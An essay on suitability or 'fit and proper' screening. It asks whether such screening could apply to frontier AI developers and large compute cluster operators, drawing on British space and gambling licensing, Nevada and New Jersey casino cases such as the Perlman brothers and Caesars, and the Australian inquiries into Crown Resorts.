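# Suitability screening of frontier AI developers and operators of large compute clusters

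## What a suitability test is and where it could apply in AI

Suitability screening is how a government decides whether it can trust an applicant, its owners and its managers with a licensed activity. Casino operators, bankers and companies that launch rockets already go through some form of it, which British and Commonwealth law usually calls a "fit and proper" test. It is still an open question whether such screening belongs in artificial intelligence, where a handful of companies train the most capable models and other firms run the data centres used for training.

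### Approving a product and approving a person

A gambling regulator that traces the money behind a casino is judging a person, which in law includes companies, whereas a drug regulator that weighs trial results is judging a product. Some regimes judge both in one application. For example, anyone who wants to launch a rocket from Britain needs a licence, and the Civil Aviation Authority's *Applying for a licence under the Space Industry Act 2018* (2024) sets out what the applicant must supply. A safety case explains what could go wrong with the launch and how the operator has made those risks as low as reasonably practicable. Separate documents cover the directors, executive officers and holders of key posts, each of whom must be fit and proper. The applicant must meet both the safety and the fitness requirements.

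In AI, American lawmakers have leaned towards product approval, as in the bill Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. According to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025), the Department of Energy would run a testing programme for the most advanced models, and developers could not put a model on the market until it met the safety criteria. A developer that went ahead without taking part would pay $1 million a day. The criteria concern the model itself, including its training data and weights (the learned numbers that turn an input into an output). Nextgov's account does not mention the developer's owners.

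Approving a model and approving its developer are separate checks, and neither can replace the other. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper by 24 contributors from universities, think tanks and AI companies, argued that dangerous capabilities can appear unpredictably and that nobody can test a general-purpose model on every task it might perform. If this is right, a regulator who approves a model is also relying on its developer to keep looking for problems and report them, and so is implicitly judging the developer. The same unpredictability limits what a character test can do, since an honest and competent firm may still train a model that surprises it.

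A law can also target companies without testing their suitability. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) proposed that statutes cover large AI developers instead of particular models or uses. Their proposal determines who carries the legal duties, and a legislature could adopt it without assessing whether any given developer is fit to be in the business.

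### Licence and registration

A licence is permission that an applicant needs before it begins, and that the authority can refuse or later revoke. Registration is a duty to file information, usually without the authority assessing the filer. Anderljung and colleagues wanted registration and reporting so that regulators could see who was developing what, but a regulator that only keeps a register normally cannot turn away a company because of who owns it.

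A scheme's name does not reliably show whether it includes a suitability test. Laboratories "register" under the US Federal Select Agent Program, which covers dangerous pathogens and toxins, but the programme also includes a suitability check, in the form of security risk assessments meant to keep bad actors away from the material. It is safer to judge a scheme by what an official may refuse, and on what grounds, than by its name.

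### The parts of the test

Section 8 of the Space Industry Act sets out most of a suitability test in a few lines. The regulator may grant a licence only if satisfied that doing so will not impair national security, is consistent with Britain's international obligations and is not contrary to the national interest. It must also be satisfied that the applicant has the financial and technical resources to carry out the licensed activity, and that both the applicant and the people who will act for it are fit and proper. Section 8 does not define "fit and proper".

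The British gambling regulator has had to spell out its own criteria. The Gambling Commission's *Licensing, compliance and enforcement under the Gambling Act 2005* lists five matters on which it wants evidence:

- identity and ownership, including how open the applicant is about who finances the business and who profits from it
- finances, meaning both adequate resources and a legitimate source for them
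- integrity, which covers honesty and a willingness to comply with the regulator
- competence, judged on experience, qualifications and history
- criminality, meaning the criminal records of the applicant and of people relevant to the application

As well as the applicant company, the Commission may examine anyone likely to have a role or an interest in the business, along with shadow directors (people who steer a board without sitting on it) and the ultimate beneficial owners, who own or control the company even if the shares are registered in another name. Applicants must list every shareholder with 3 per cent or more, and those with more than 10 per cent fill in a separate form so that the Commission can check them. If a trust or a nominee holds the shares, the Commission asks who really owns or controls them. People and firms with relevant links to the applicant, whether through ownership,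 finance, control, family or business, are called its associates.

Gambling companies objected to this reach. In the consultation that preceded the current wording, some respondents argued that the test should concentrate on the board and management team, because a public company does not choose its shareholders. In its *Licensing, Compliance and Enforcement Policy* response, the Gambling Commission rejected a separate rule for public companies and promised only to apply the criteria in proportion to risk. Respondents also wanted a definition of "willingness to comply with regulatory responsibilities". The Commission did not provide one, but said it would give an applicant specific examples if a concern arose in their case. Such vagueness is a weakness of suitability tests because it makes applicants rely more on the judgment of the official who applies the criteria.

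Similarly worded tests can also involve very different amounts of checking. For a space licence, the main evidence that a director is fit and proper is a document covering at least five years of employment and any relevant qualifications. The Civil Aviation Authority can look for contrary evidence and hold interviews, but the document gives far more evidence of competence than of character. The UK Space Agency checks links to foreign actors more closely. Applicants declare foreign ownership and answer a questionnaire on matters such as third-party influence, and the agency reviews their answers, with help from the Ministry of Defence and the security agencies where the answers warrant it. The Gambling Commission may consult police forces at home and abroad, the tax authority, court records and foreign regulators.

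An applicant with a bad mark can still get a licence. A conviction for a relevant offence makes the criminality part of a gambling application "inadequate", the lowest of four grades, but the Commission considers how serious the offence was, how long ago it happened and how it relates to gambling before taking an overall view. In space licensing, the applicant can sometimes fix the problem by nominating someone else for the post, although a controlling owner is much harder to replace than a manager.

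The burden of proof falls on the applicant in both regimes. The Gambling Commission describes a "positive obligation on applicants" and says it will not grant an operating licence until it is "fully satisfied" that the proceeds of crime are not financing the operation. The Space Industry Act requires the regulator to be "satisfied" before it grants a licence. A licensing official who is left in doubt can refuse the application, without having to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt as a prosecutor must. The space regulator may refuse a licence even to an applicant who meets every criterion in section 8.

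The Gambling Commission can license only some of the proposed activities, or attach conditions that restrict what the licensee may do. It continues to check suitability after granting a licence. Licensees must report changes of ownership or control, which matters because a new owner may be unsuitable. Revocation is the last resort. Unlike refusal, it comes when the company already has customers, staff and investors, who will suffer from it.

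An applicant who is refused can usually challenge the decision, but what the challenge can achieve depends on the type of review. In a merits review, a tribunal decides afresh whether the decision was right. Under section 144 of the *Gambling Act 2005*, for example, the tribunal can affirm the Gambling Commission's decision, quash it, substitute another decision the Commission could have made, or send the matter back. In a judicial review, a court considers only whether the decision was lawful and fairly made. If it was not, the same official usually decides again, and may refuse again for better reasons.

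The First-tier Tribunal ordered the Gambling Commission to grant the pub company Greene King an operating licence that the Commission had refused. In December 2014 the Commission announced that it had permission to appeal (Gambling Commission, 2014), and the case went to the Upper Tribunal. In the judgment, published by The National Archives, the judge complained that counsel on both sides sometimes argued the merits, although appeals at that level concern errors of law.

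### Frontier models, large compute clusters and the three licensing points

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. In a white paper, Anderljung and colleagues defined the term as a highly capable foundation model that could pose severe risks to public safety. A foundation model is a model trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks, such as the models behind chatbots. Anderljung and colleagues conceded that their definition was too imprecise for regulation.

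Lawmakers have therefore based thresholds on the number of arithmetic operations used in training, which can be counted. New York's law and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill of 2025 both use 10^26, or a hundred million billion billion. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains why this measure is appealing. Pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from a huge body of data, uses scarce chips and energy that regulators can track, and its scale has roughly predicted the model's capability. The paper also questions whether this will last. If developers find other ways to make models more capable, a threshold based on training would pick out the wrong companies, and a suitability test that relied on it would miss some of the most important applicants.

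Large compute clusters are data centres, or linked groups of them, with enough AI chips to train or run frontier models. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) describes sites with thousands of leading chips. Some developers own their hardware, but many rent it from, or partner with, compute providers such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon. A model starts as a set of random numbers, which training adjusts until the model can write software or pass a bar exam.

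Smith identified three points at which a government could require a licence: when someone assembles the hardware, when a developer trains a model on it, and when the developer releases the model for use. In his example, Microsoft would need a licence for the data centres where training takes place. OpenAI would need one licence to train a frontier model in an approved data centre and another to offer the finished model to customers. A government could also combine these into one licence, or require a licence only for deployment and review at that stage how the model was trained.

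Product approval fits most naturally at deployment, when there is a finished model to examine. At the hardware and training stages, an official has to judge the plans, the facilities and the people instead. Smith, and separately Anderljung and colleagues, gave reasons for not waiting until deployment. A thief could take a model from a poorly secured cluster before anyone applies to release it, and developers may use a model internally well before they sell access to it. These arguments establish that testing only finished models would come too late for some of the risks, but not that officials should vet a company's owners.

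The applicant also differs by stage. The owner of the cluster would apply for a hardware licence, and the associates worth examining would include its customers, because a trustworthy owner can have dangerous customers. The developer would apply for a training licence, and its investors and senior staff would be examined as associates.

### The proposals of 2023

Licensing frontier developers became a serious proposal in Washington in 2023. Anderljung and colleagues suggested requiring a licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and possibly another to develop one, but only for the highest-risk activities and only where other approaches seemed inadequate. The conditions they had in mind were safety practices, namely protecting models from theft, keeping a register of risks and incidents, and assessing the dangers before starting a new training run.

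The white paper addresses who should hold a licence only in a footnote, which observes that a government "could license either the activity or the entity". Elsewhere it mentions, as parallels from other fields, the screening in the Select Agent Program and the power of the US Securities and Exchange Commission to bar people from serving as directors of public companies. It does not propose that a regulator look into an AI company's shareholders or its executives' records.

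Blumenthal and Hawley's bipartisan framework, published by Senator Blumenthal's office in September 2023, was similar in this respect. It would require companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models to register with an independent oversight body and, under licensing requirements, to maintain programmes for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and incident reporting. Its only requirement about personal trustworthiness was a set of strong conflict-of-interest rules for the oversight body's own staff. It called for export controls and sanctions to keep American technology from hostile states, but included no check on whether such a state had invested in a company seeking a licence.

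Smith's list of licence terms, published in January 2024, followed the same pattern, covering information security, testing, and monitoring after release. The closest he came to vetting people was suggesting that developers run programmes against insider threats, which would leave the screening to the companies.

Congress has not enacted a licensing regime since. Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, a law-firm survey from late 2026, found that federal proposals for audits, incident reports and evaluations before deployment had not become law. The state laws in California, New York and Illinois are based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Developers have also drafted rules for themselves. In October 2026 CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill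 to lawmakers, Politico reports* described a bill under which a federal judge could suspend a model that posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Independent evaluators would examine the laboratory as well as its models, but suspension would depend on the danger the model posed.

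## Casino licensing in Nevada and New Jersey

Casino regulators in Nevada and New Jersey have for decades looked into executives' business partners and shareholders' families. None of the AI proposals described so far would have a regulator do either. Casino regulators do so because organised crime was involved in the industry before they were. After Nevada legalised casinos in 1931, gangsters financed several of the big Las Vegas resorts and held hidden shares in them. In 1957 the state's supreme court warned that legalisation could give organised crime a refuge, and said the state therefore had to scrutinise the character and background of everyone who wanted to run a casino. Fritz (1981), a New Jersey appeal judge, quoted the warning in *In Re Boardwalk Regency Casino License Appl* and held that his state had to be just as careful.

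New Jersey could draw on Nevada's history when it opened Atlantic City to casinos in the late 1970s. The New Jersey State Commission of Investigation, which looks into organised crime and corruption, called the industry a vulnerable target for criminals and recommended that one body investigate applicants and another decide. While the bill was being drafted, it reminded legislators that the referendum campaign had promised the "strictest statutory controls in the world". The state adopted the two-body structure. The Division of Gaming Enforcement investigates and makes recommendations, and the Casino Control Commission hears and decides applications under the State of New Jersey's *Article 4. Casino Control Commission*.

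### The two tests

The Nevada statute *NRS 463.170* requires the Nevada Gaming Commission to be satisfied that an applicant has good character, honesty and integrity. The applicant's past activities, criminal record, reputation, habits and associations must not endanger the public interest, make gambling harder to regulate, or increase the danger of unfair or illegal practices. A casino operator also needs business competence and enough money from a suitable source, and the Commission may reject a lender who would fail the character test. The section does not define "associations", and an associate can count against the applicant without having a conviction.

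The State of New Jersey's *Article 6. Licensing*, which forms part of the Casino Control Act, is more specific. Applicants hand over information about their family, habits, reputation, arrests, finances and "business, professional and personal associates", going back at least ten years. They also produce letters from the police where they live and work, and from gambling regulators anywhere else they have run casinos. Section 86 lists the grounds on which the Commission must refuse a licence, including:

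- failure to prove that one is qualified
- hiding or misstating a material fact
- conviction for any of a long list of offences, although an applicant can try to show that one more than ten years old should not disqualify them automatically
- making money systematically in ways that violate the state's "criminal or civil public policies"
- being a career offender, or an associate of a career offender or a "career offender cartel"

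The last ground applies to an associate only if the link creates a reasonable belief that the association is "inimical to the policy of this act and to gaming operations". New York later used nearly the same clause for its own casinos. The New York Legislature's *N.Y. Racing, Pari-Mutuel Wagering and Breeding Law Section 1318* defines a career offender as a person who pursues crime as an occupation for economic gain, and a cartel as any group of such people working together. By statute, New Jersey's officials have less discretion than Nevada's, since they must refuse an applicant with a bad enough association. In practice, they can also treat an association as a reason to doubt the applicant's character, as they did in their best-known case.

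Both states put the burden of proof on the applicant. New Jersey requires "clear and convincing evidence", which Judge Fritz described as evidence that produces a firm belief in the truth of what someone alleges. This standard lies between the ordinary civil one (more likely than not) and the criminal one (beyond reasonable doubt). A high standard of proof usually protects the person whose conduct is in question, but here it works against the applicant, who has to meet it.

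In New Jersey, the people who must pass suitability screening include the officers and directors of the company that applies, anyone with a beneficial interest in its shares, and anyone who could control it or elect most of its board. They also include the officers and directors of its holding companies and anyone who owns 5 per cent or more of a holding company, although the Division's director can excuse some of them. Financial backers must pass if they hold 25 per cent or more of the debt connected with the casino, or 10 per cent once the borrower has defaulted. Banks lending in the ordinary course of business are exempt. An institutional investor, such as a pension fund, can get a waiver for a stake of less than 25 per cent in a holding company if it certifies that it bought the shares as an investment and does not intend to influence the business. Nevada has separate rules for publicly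 traded corporations, but everyone with a direct or indirect interest in a limited-liability company must individually qualify before the state licenses it.

New Jersey also plans for owners who are found unsuitable. A publicly traded casino company must state in its charter that a disqualified shareholder has to sell. A private company must have the right to buy back shares at the lower of the market price and the purchase price if the Commission disapproves a transfer. Leases of casino buildings must normally let the operator buy out an unsuitable landlord for a sum fixed in advance. These clauses make it easier to remove an unsuitable owner because every investor has to accept the possibility of removal before investing.

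Applicants largely pay for their own investigations. In New Jersey, someone who wants clearance before buying into a casino company pays for all the investigations and proceedings, unless a casino agrees to pay, and licence applicants pay for criminal-record checks. In Nevada, Senator Keith Ashworth told the Nevada Assembly Judiciary Committee (1977) that a licensing investigation could cost up to about half a million dollars. He was presenting the industry's argument that the state should pay for any further inquiries once it had licensed someone. According to LexPlug's *State v. Glusman*, the Nevada Supreme Court ruled in 1982 that the state could examine a man whose dress shops rented space in two casino hotels, but could not make him pay for the examination, because he was not in the gambling business.

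### The Perlman brothers and Caesars

Caesars World grew out of a single hot-dog restaurant, which Clifford and Stuart Perlman bought in 1956 for $25,000. They expanded it into a chain of almost 400, and in 1969 they negotiated the purchase of Caesars Palace in Las Vegas for $60 million. When the company applied for a licence in Atlantic City through a subsidiary, Boardwalk Regency, Clifford was chairman and chief executive of Caesars World and owned about 10 per cent of its shares. Stuart was vice-chairman and owned about 8 per cent. The company had about 70,000 shareholders.

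The New Jersey Commission found everyone in the corporate structure qualified except the two brothers. Of its several concerns, Judge Fritz recounted most fully Clifford Perlman's relationship with Alvin Malnik, a businessman whom the press had linked to Meyer Lansky, a reputed organised-crime figure. Malnik had once been indicted for tax fraud but had no criminal convictions. Caesars' directors learned in July 1971 that federal law-enforcement agencies apparently believed he was involved in organised crime. The following year Perlman went into a venture with him, the Cricket Club. In November 1972 the chairman of Nevada's Gaming Control Board, which investigates applicants for the Nevada Commission, told Perlman that he was worried about the association. Perlman nevertheless led his company into another deal with Malnik in late 1974. The New Jersey Commission found no credible explanation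 in the record for why he had done so.

The Perlmans pointed out that other reputable people and financial institutions had done business with Malnik. They said Clifford had tried repeatedly to get out of the Cricket Club and had eventually left at heavy personal cost. The former Nevada chairman testified that he was satisfied with those efforts, and witnesses from business and banking vouched for both brothers.

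Judge Fritz and his colleagues on the appeal court declined to reweigh this evidence. The commissioners had chosen between conflicting accounts, and the court would uphold their findings if they could reasonably have reached them on the whole record. The Perlman brothers had to prove their good character, and the judge wrote that in such a sensitive field "to doubt is most certainly to deny". They had failed to prove it, so the Commission did not have to find that they were of bad character.

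The brothers also argued that the state was punishing them for guilt by association. Fritz assumed for the sake of argument that the associations had been innocent. He thought the Commission had been properly disturbed by the brothers' "insensitivity" to how those associations affected the industry and public confidence in it. He added that by insisting the deals had been lawful and ethical, the brothers showed they still did not see the problem. An applicant can hardly win on those terms, since defending the conduct becomes further evidence against him. The finding against Clifford is easier to defend than this reasoning, because a regulator had given him a specific warning and he had done business with Malnik again. The finding against Stuart rested on much less. When he complained that there was "virtually no evidence" directed at him, the court replied, in the Commission's words, that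 he and Clifford were "more than just brothers".

The Commission ordered Boardwalk Regency either to end the Perlmans' involvement in every company in the Caesars group, in New Jersey or elsewhere, or to leave the state. In October 1981, while the litigation continued, the brothers agreed to sell their shares and resign, but Clifford would keep running the subsidiary that owned Caesars Palace in Las Vegas. The Commission approved the agreement except for Clifford's continued role.

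By then the appeal court had upheld most of the order but removed the ban on the Perlmans' involvement in Caesars' non-gambling businesses outside New Jersey. It thought that any influence from so far away would be too weak to justify the restriction, and that the Commission could act later if such influence appeared. Justice Clifford (1982), writing for the state supreme court in *In Re Boardwalk Regency Corp. Casino License*, restored the ban. He reasoned that the brothers had dominated the group for years and that the Commission was entitled to prevent their influence instead of waiting to react to it. Caesars had complained that losing the Perlmans did it serious harm, and the court took this as confirmation of how much influence they had.

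One justice, Pashman, dissented in part. The brothers had by then sold their shares and given up their posts in the parent companies, and nobody had made a finding on whether they could still control the Atlantic City casino from a job elsewhere in the group. The majority relied on their likely influence instead, but Pashman would have sent the case back for the Commission to decide whether they had control. His objection has force, because under the Act a person without shares or office needed to qualify only if the Commission considered them able to control the licensee or otherwise thought their qualification appropriate.

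The Commission also refused other applicants in Atlantic City. A newspaper list reproduced in *Past AC license denials* (2007) includes the chairman of Bally Manufacturing, rejected because of business dealings with an alleged organised-crime figure, and Hugh Hefner's Playboy Enterprises, which had already opened its casino when it was refused a permanent licence in 1982. But troubling conduct did not always lead to refusal. In 1985, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Resorts Wins Permit Renewal in New Jersey*, the Commission voted 3 to 1 to renew Resorts' licence, even though $421,000 in payments had indirectly reached the prime minister of the Bahamas while the company was negotiating to open a casino there. The Commission attached minor conditions meant to improve internal controls, and the state's attorney general said he would consider an appeal.

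### MGM and Pansy Ho

A quarter of a century after the Perlman judgment, New Jersey's investigators objected to MGM Mirage's partner in Macau, the businesswoman Pansy Ho. MGM Mirage owned half of the Borgata, a large Atlantic City casino, and had formed an equal partnership with Ho to build a casino in Macau, a Chinese territory where her father, Stanley Ho, had held the gambling monopoly for about forty years. Investigators in several countries had alleged that he had links to the Chinese organised-crime groups known as triads, but he denied the allegations.

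Nevada's regulators examined MGM's Macau partnership with Pansy Ho and accepted it in 2007. Two years later New Jersey's Division of Gaming Enforcement concluded that Ho was an unsuitable partner because of her father's alleged triad links and her financial ties to him, and recommended that MGM disengage from her. The Casino Control Commission never ruled on the recommendation. In March 2010 MGM settled with the Division, keeping the Macau business and agreeing to place its half of the Borgata in Atlantic City in a trust for sale.

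MGM's half of the Borgata was still in the trust when the company asked to return to New Jersey. By then its relationship with Ho had changed, because the Macau company's 2011 share listing in Hong Kong had left MGM with a majority stake and Ho with a minority stake. The Commission approved MGM's return in September 2014, and two years later MGM bought the other half of the Borgata.

The different tests probably explain part of the disagreement. A Nevada official has to decide whether an association threatens the public interest, which leaves room to conclude that a daughter runs her business separately or that an American partner can keep a Macau casino clean. A New Jersey licensee has to remove doubt by clear and convincing evidence, and the Perlman judgment allowed the Commission to treat close family ties as a reason for doubt. The two states also had different interests at stake. MGM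 was one of the largest casino operators in Las Vegas, so a finding against it would have harmed a central part of Nevada's economy, while in New Jersey it held half of one casino. No public evidence proves that these interests influenced either regulator. Because MGM settled, no court tested the Division's view of Pansy Ho, and she had no judgment to appeal.

### Can the applicant go to court?

Frank Rosenthal was executive consultant to the chairman of Argent Corporation, which owned three hotel-casinos around Las Vegas. In 1975 the Nevada Commission decided that, despite his title, he had enough influence over them to need a licence of his own. In January 1976 it unanimously refused him the licence, on the ground that licensing him would tend to bring discredit on the state. It cited a North Carolina court's finding that he had conspired to bribe an amateur athlete, testimony in the US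 Senate that he had tried to bribe a college football player, statements by police officers that he had admitted corrupting public officials, and his exclusion from racetracks in Florida. Rosenthal took Nevada to court and lost.

In *State v. Rosenthal* (1977), the Nevada Supreme Court, in an opinion by Justice Thompson, fully reversed a lower court decision that had overturned the refusal and declared parts of the gambling law unconstitutional for lack of clear standards. The court reasoned that gambling is a privilege conferred by the state, not a right. Nevada could ban it altogether, as it could ban the sale of liquor, without infringing the freedom to pursue a useful trade. The legislature had given the Commission "full and absolute power" to deny an application for any cause it deemed reasonable. It had allowed judicial review for disciplined licensees but not for rejected applicants.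 The court found this distinction reasonable because a licensee has a property interest to lose.

A refused applicant in Nevada therefore could not ask a court to re-examine the evidence, but could still challenge the constitutionality of the statute. The judges also noted that Rosenthal had had hearings before both the Board and the Commission, with two lawyers, seventeen witnesses and seven letters of support. Much of the case against him was hearsay, which casino regulators could accept. But he knew what the material was, unlike some applicants who face closed evidence, which the decision-maker relies on but the applicant may not see in full.

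Rosenthal won on one point, which concerned his ordinary work permit as a casino employee. State rules could have cancelled the permit automatically once the Commission refused him the licence, but the court ruled that it was an existing privilege, which the state could not take away without notice and a hearing. Barely a month later, legislators discussed a provision barring anyone refused a key-employee licence from staying at that casino in any capacity, according to the Nevada Legislature's *Minutes of Joint Hearing* (1977). The permit came before the Supreme Court of Nevada again in 1980, in *Rosenthal v. State Ex Rel. Nevada Gaming Commission*. One justice accepted that the statutes could be read to bar him from every job at the casino, but agreed with the majority that he was first entitled to specific notice and a chance to be heard.

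Some Nevada gaming lawyers think the privilege doctrine has outlived its purpose. Whittemore (2024), writing for the state bar, argued that the law was right for its time but now feeds "the perception that gaming is still shady", even though the state depends on the industry. Her criticism is relevant to how far other regulators could borrow the doctrine, because in *Rosenthal* it depended on treating gambling as a vice that the state merely tolerates. Courts would have trouble treating banking or telecommunications that way.

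New Jersey's law similarly declares a policy to "preclude the creation of any property right" in a casino licence. Yet the Perlmans and Caesars could take the Commission's decision through two levels of appeal, and the judges reviewed the findings as well as the law. Judge Fritz said that the court owed no deference to the Commission's reading of a statute, and little to its expertise, because the Commission was too new to have built up much. If the evidence did not support the findings, the court could reverse them, send the case back or, in a clear case, make its own findings. This is more than ordinary judicial review allows, but less than the merits review available to a British gambling company.

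Appeals also took time. The Commission had told Boardwalk Regency to make its choice by 26 November 1980, but the state supreme court suspended the conditions until it ruled in July 1982. The Atlantic City casino stayed open throughout, and Clifford Perlman was still in charge of Caesars Palace when the judgment came. A regulator who feared immediate harm from an unsuitable person would find such a delay hard to accept.

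### Illegal bookmakers in Las Vegas

A Nevada licensee must meet the suitability standards for as long as it holds the licence, and the Commission can discipline it if it fails. Recent cases have concerned customers more than owners. In March 2025 the Commission fined Resorts World Las Vegas $10.5 million in a settlement, after the Control Board accused the casino of letting people with ties to illegal bookmaking gamble there. One of them was Mathew Bowyer, who had pleaded guilty to running an illegal betting business. The following month MGM Resorts agreed to pay $8.5 million over similar failures involving another illegal bookmaker, Wayne Nix.

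Both companies kept their licences, but in December 2024 the Commission revoked the personal licence of Scott Sibella, who had been president of the MGM Grand and then of Resorts World. He had pleaded guilty in federal court to failing to report suspicious transactions while at the MGM Grand. Regulators could remove one executive without closing a resort that employs thousands of people, much as New Jersey had removed the Perlmans and let Caesars open. Australian authorities had already faced a harder case at Crown and Star, where they found the operating companies themselves unsuitable but let them continue.

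## Australian casino operators found unsuitable and allowed to continue

In mid-2019 Australian newspapers accused Crown Resorts of laundering money and working with organised crime. The company ran casinos in Melbourne and Perth and was building a third in Sydney. Its largest shareholder was CPH, James Packer's private company. Between February 2021 and March 2022 inquiries in three states concluded that Crown was unsuitable, yet all three casinos now operate under the Crown name.

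### The three inquiries into Crown

The New South Wales regulator appointed Patricia Bergin, a former judge, to decide whether Crown's Sydney subsidiary was suitable to hold its licence and whether Crown Resorts was suitable to be its close associate. In February 2021 she found that neither was suitable. *The Bergin Inquiry*, a chapter of the later report by Victoria's Royal Commission into the Casino Operator and Licence, summarises her reasons. From 2014 to 2019 Crown had enabled or facilitated money laundering through the bank accounts of two subsidiaries, despite warnings from its bankers. From 2012 to 2020 it had worked with junket operators, who brought high rollers from mainland China to its casinos. It kept dealing with some of them after press reports and its own background checks had linked them to triads and other criminal groups. Its aggressive sales policy in China had also put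 its staff there at risk of arrest. In October 2016 Chinese police detained 19 of them, and 16 went to prison.

Crown later accepted that Bergin could properly reach her conclusion about Crown Resorts, but it worded its admissions carefully, saying it had facilitated the laundering "inadvertently" and had relied on its own due diligence in dealing with the junkets. On that account, Crown was careless, and better controls might have been enough to fix the problem.

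Dishonesty towards the gambling regulator was a large part of the case in Victoria, though it was not among Bergin's three principal findings. The state appointed Ray Finkelstein, a retired federal judge, to run a royal commission, which reported in October 2021. He called Crown Melbourne's conduct "disgraceful", his shorthand for illegal, dishonest, unethical and exploitative. According to the *Overview* of the Royal Commission into the Casino Operator and Licence, wealthy Chinese customers transferred up to A$160 million to Crown's hotel between 2012 and 2016, supposedly for hotel services but really for gambling. The scheme helped them evade China's currency laws and probably allowed money laundering. The commission also exposed a plan, dating from 2011, to claim tax deductions that Crown's own lawyers had advised were not, or probably not, allowable. Crown had repaid more than A$61.5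 million in tax and interest by the time Finkelstein reported. It had hidden the nature of the deductions from the regulator, and had also bullied the regulator, given it false or misleading information and delayed its investigations.

The regulator had reviewed Crown's suitability in 2018, two years after the arrests in China, but could not take them into account. In *How a ‘disgraceful’ casino was rebuilt* (Planzer, 2025), Andrew Scott, deputy chair of the body that replaced the regulator, explained that the investigation was still unfinished because Crown had claimed legal privilege over much of the relevant material. The regulator fined Crown over the arrests in 2021, imposing the legal maximum of A$1 million. Scott thought such penalties were little more than a cost of doing business.

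Western Australia's royal commission reported in March 2022. It found that Crown had facilitated money laundering in Perth, let in junkets with links to criminals, and failed to be open and accountable with the state's gambling commission, according to HR Career's *'Unsuitable' Crown keeps licence*. The royal commission also found failings by the state's regulators. Crown got two years to carry out the 59 recommendations, according to Hit Network's *Perth Casino Royal Commission Finds Crown Unfit To Hold Gaming Licence*.

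The Sydney finding was the easiest to enforce because the casino had not yet opened. The finding delayed the opening until 2022, according to DLGSC, the Western Australian government department that oversaw gambling. The casinos in Melbourne and Perth had been open for decades.

### Why Victoria left the licence in force

Victorian law requires a casino operator to be of good repute, "having regard to character, honesty and integrity", and to have adequate finances and reputable associates. Crown argued that it met this test because it had become a new organisation. It had replaced most of its directors and senior managers with people Finkelstein considered honest and capable. He rejected the argument in *Suitability and the public interest*, from the Royal Commission into the Casino Operator and Licence, because the statute required a licensee to be suitable now and Crown had barely started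 its reforms.

Finkelstein also disagreed with Bergin about what makes a company suitable. She had assumed that its suitability could change with the people who ran it. He preferred the view of Elise Bant, a law professor, that a company's character also depends on its systems, policies and habits, so new directors will not be enough if those allow wrongdoing. This helps explain why he wanted years of supervision, whereas New Jersey had let Caesars open once the company had removed the Perlman brothers.

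After finding Crown Melbourne unsuitable, Finkelstein had to decide whether it should lose its licence. He drew on a 1982 English case in which three London gaming clubs lost their licences for serious breaches and their owners sold the companies before the appeal. The Court of Appeal held that the licensing court should have considered whether the clubs had reformed under their new owners. But it warned that cancellation would lose its force if owners could run a club disgracefully, make a lot of money and then sell it to someone respectable.

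Crown's directors meanwhile had their lawyers write to the responsible minister without copying in the commission. The lawyers warned that cancelling or suspending the licence would put Crown in default on its loans. Lenders might then demand repayment of about A$420 million in bank debt, and noteholders a further A$180 million. The lawyers also warned that more than 11,000 employees could lose their jobs or face a severe threat of losing them. In *The path to suitability*, from the Royal Commission into the Casino Operator and Licence, Finkelstein called the letter "the height of 'chutzpah'" because any such consequences would be Crown's own doing. He also thought the claims were exaggerated, since the letter contained no details of any talks with the lenders. A profitable casino could always find a buyer at some price, so most of the staff would probably keep their jobs.

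Finkelstein accepted that immediate cancellation carried a real risk of harm. The casino would probably close until a manager and then a new operator took over, and nearby hotels, restaurants and shops would lose customers while the state was still recovering from the pandemic. His terms of reference also required him to consider the cost to the state. Planzer described Crown as Victoria's largest local employer and put its taxes at hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Victoria's agreement with Crown was another obstacle, because it required compensation for certain government actions and Crown's written consent to cancellation on one of the statutory grounds. Finkelstein recommended repealing these obligations wherever Crown's own conduct was the reason for the action.

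The alternative under existing law was to suspend the licence and bring in a manager to run the casino, but Finkelstein rejected this as cumbersome. The manager would have had to negotiate with Crown, as the landlord, over shared staff, parking and access to the rest of the complex, which could have taken months. Suspension might also have stopped the reforms, and it would have depressed Crown's share price, making it harder for CPH, Packer's company, to sell its stake at a reasonable price. Finkelstein wanted CPH to sell because he thought its dominant position was damaging Crown, so the sale price mattered to him.

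Finkelstein had two main reasons for letting Crown keep its licence. The more important was his belief that Crown had the will and the capacity to reform, and the other was the economic risk. He admitted that there was no guarantee the reform would succeed, that Crown had started it only under pressure, and that it was reasonable to think Crown had forfeited its licence.

### The special manager and the two-year deadline

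Finkelstein proposed a special manager who could overrule Crown Melbourne's board without running the casino day to day. The special manager would have a director's rights except the vote, and could order the board to act or to stop. Disobeying an order would be an offence. The special manager could also attend any board meeting, inspect all the company's books and demand confidential or legally privileged information, which the regulator had been unable to get in 2018. Crown would pay the costs.

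Victoria appointed Stephen O'Bryan, a barrister and former anti-corruption commissioner, for two years. Vixio's *'Disgraceful' Crown Melbourne Leashed After Stay Of Execution* reported the government as saying that he could veto the board's decisions and that his team could see every company document.

At the end of the two years, Crown would lose its licence automatically unless the state's new regulator, the Victorian Gambling and Casino Control Commission (VGCCC), was "clearly satisfied" that Crown was suitable and that keeping the licence in force was in the public interest. Finkelstein wanted the VGCCC to decide within 90 days, based on the reports of the three Crown inquiries and the special manager, without further hearings. He also recommended a law barring appeals and judicial review of decisions that carried out his recommendations. Crown would have had far less opportunity to contest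 a cancellation than the Perlman brothers had in New Jersey.

In 2022 the American investment firm Blackstone bought all of Crown, including the stake held by Packer's company. The VGCCC approved the purchase on condition that Blackstone did not interfere with Crown Melbourne's officers or employees. New laws required a majority of directors to be independent and capped any shareholding at 5 per cent unless the regulator approved a larger one.

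The VGCCC also punished Crown for its past conduct, and its fines came to A$250 million:

- A$80 million for the hotel payments scheme
- A$120 million for letting people gamble for excessive periods and in prohibited ways
- A$30 million for its handling of cheques
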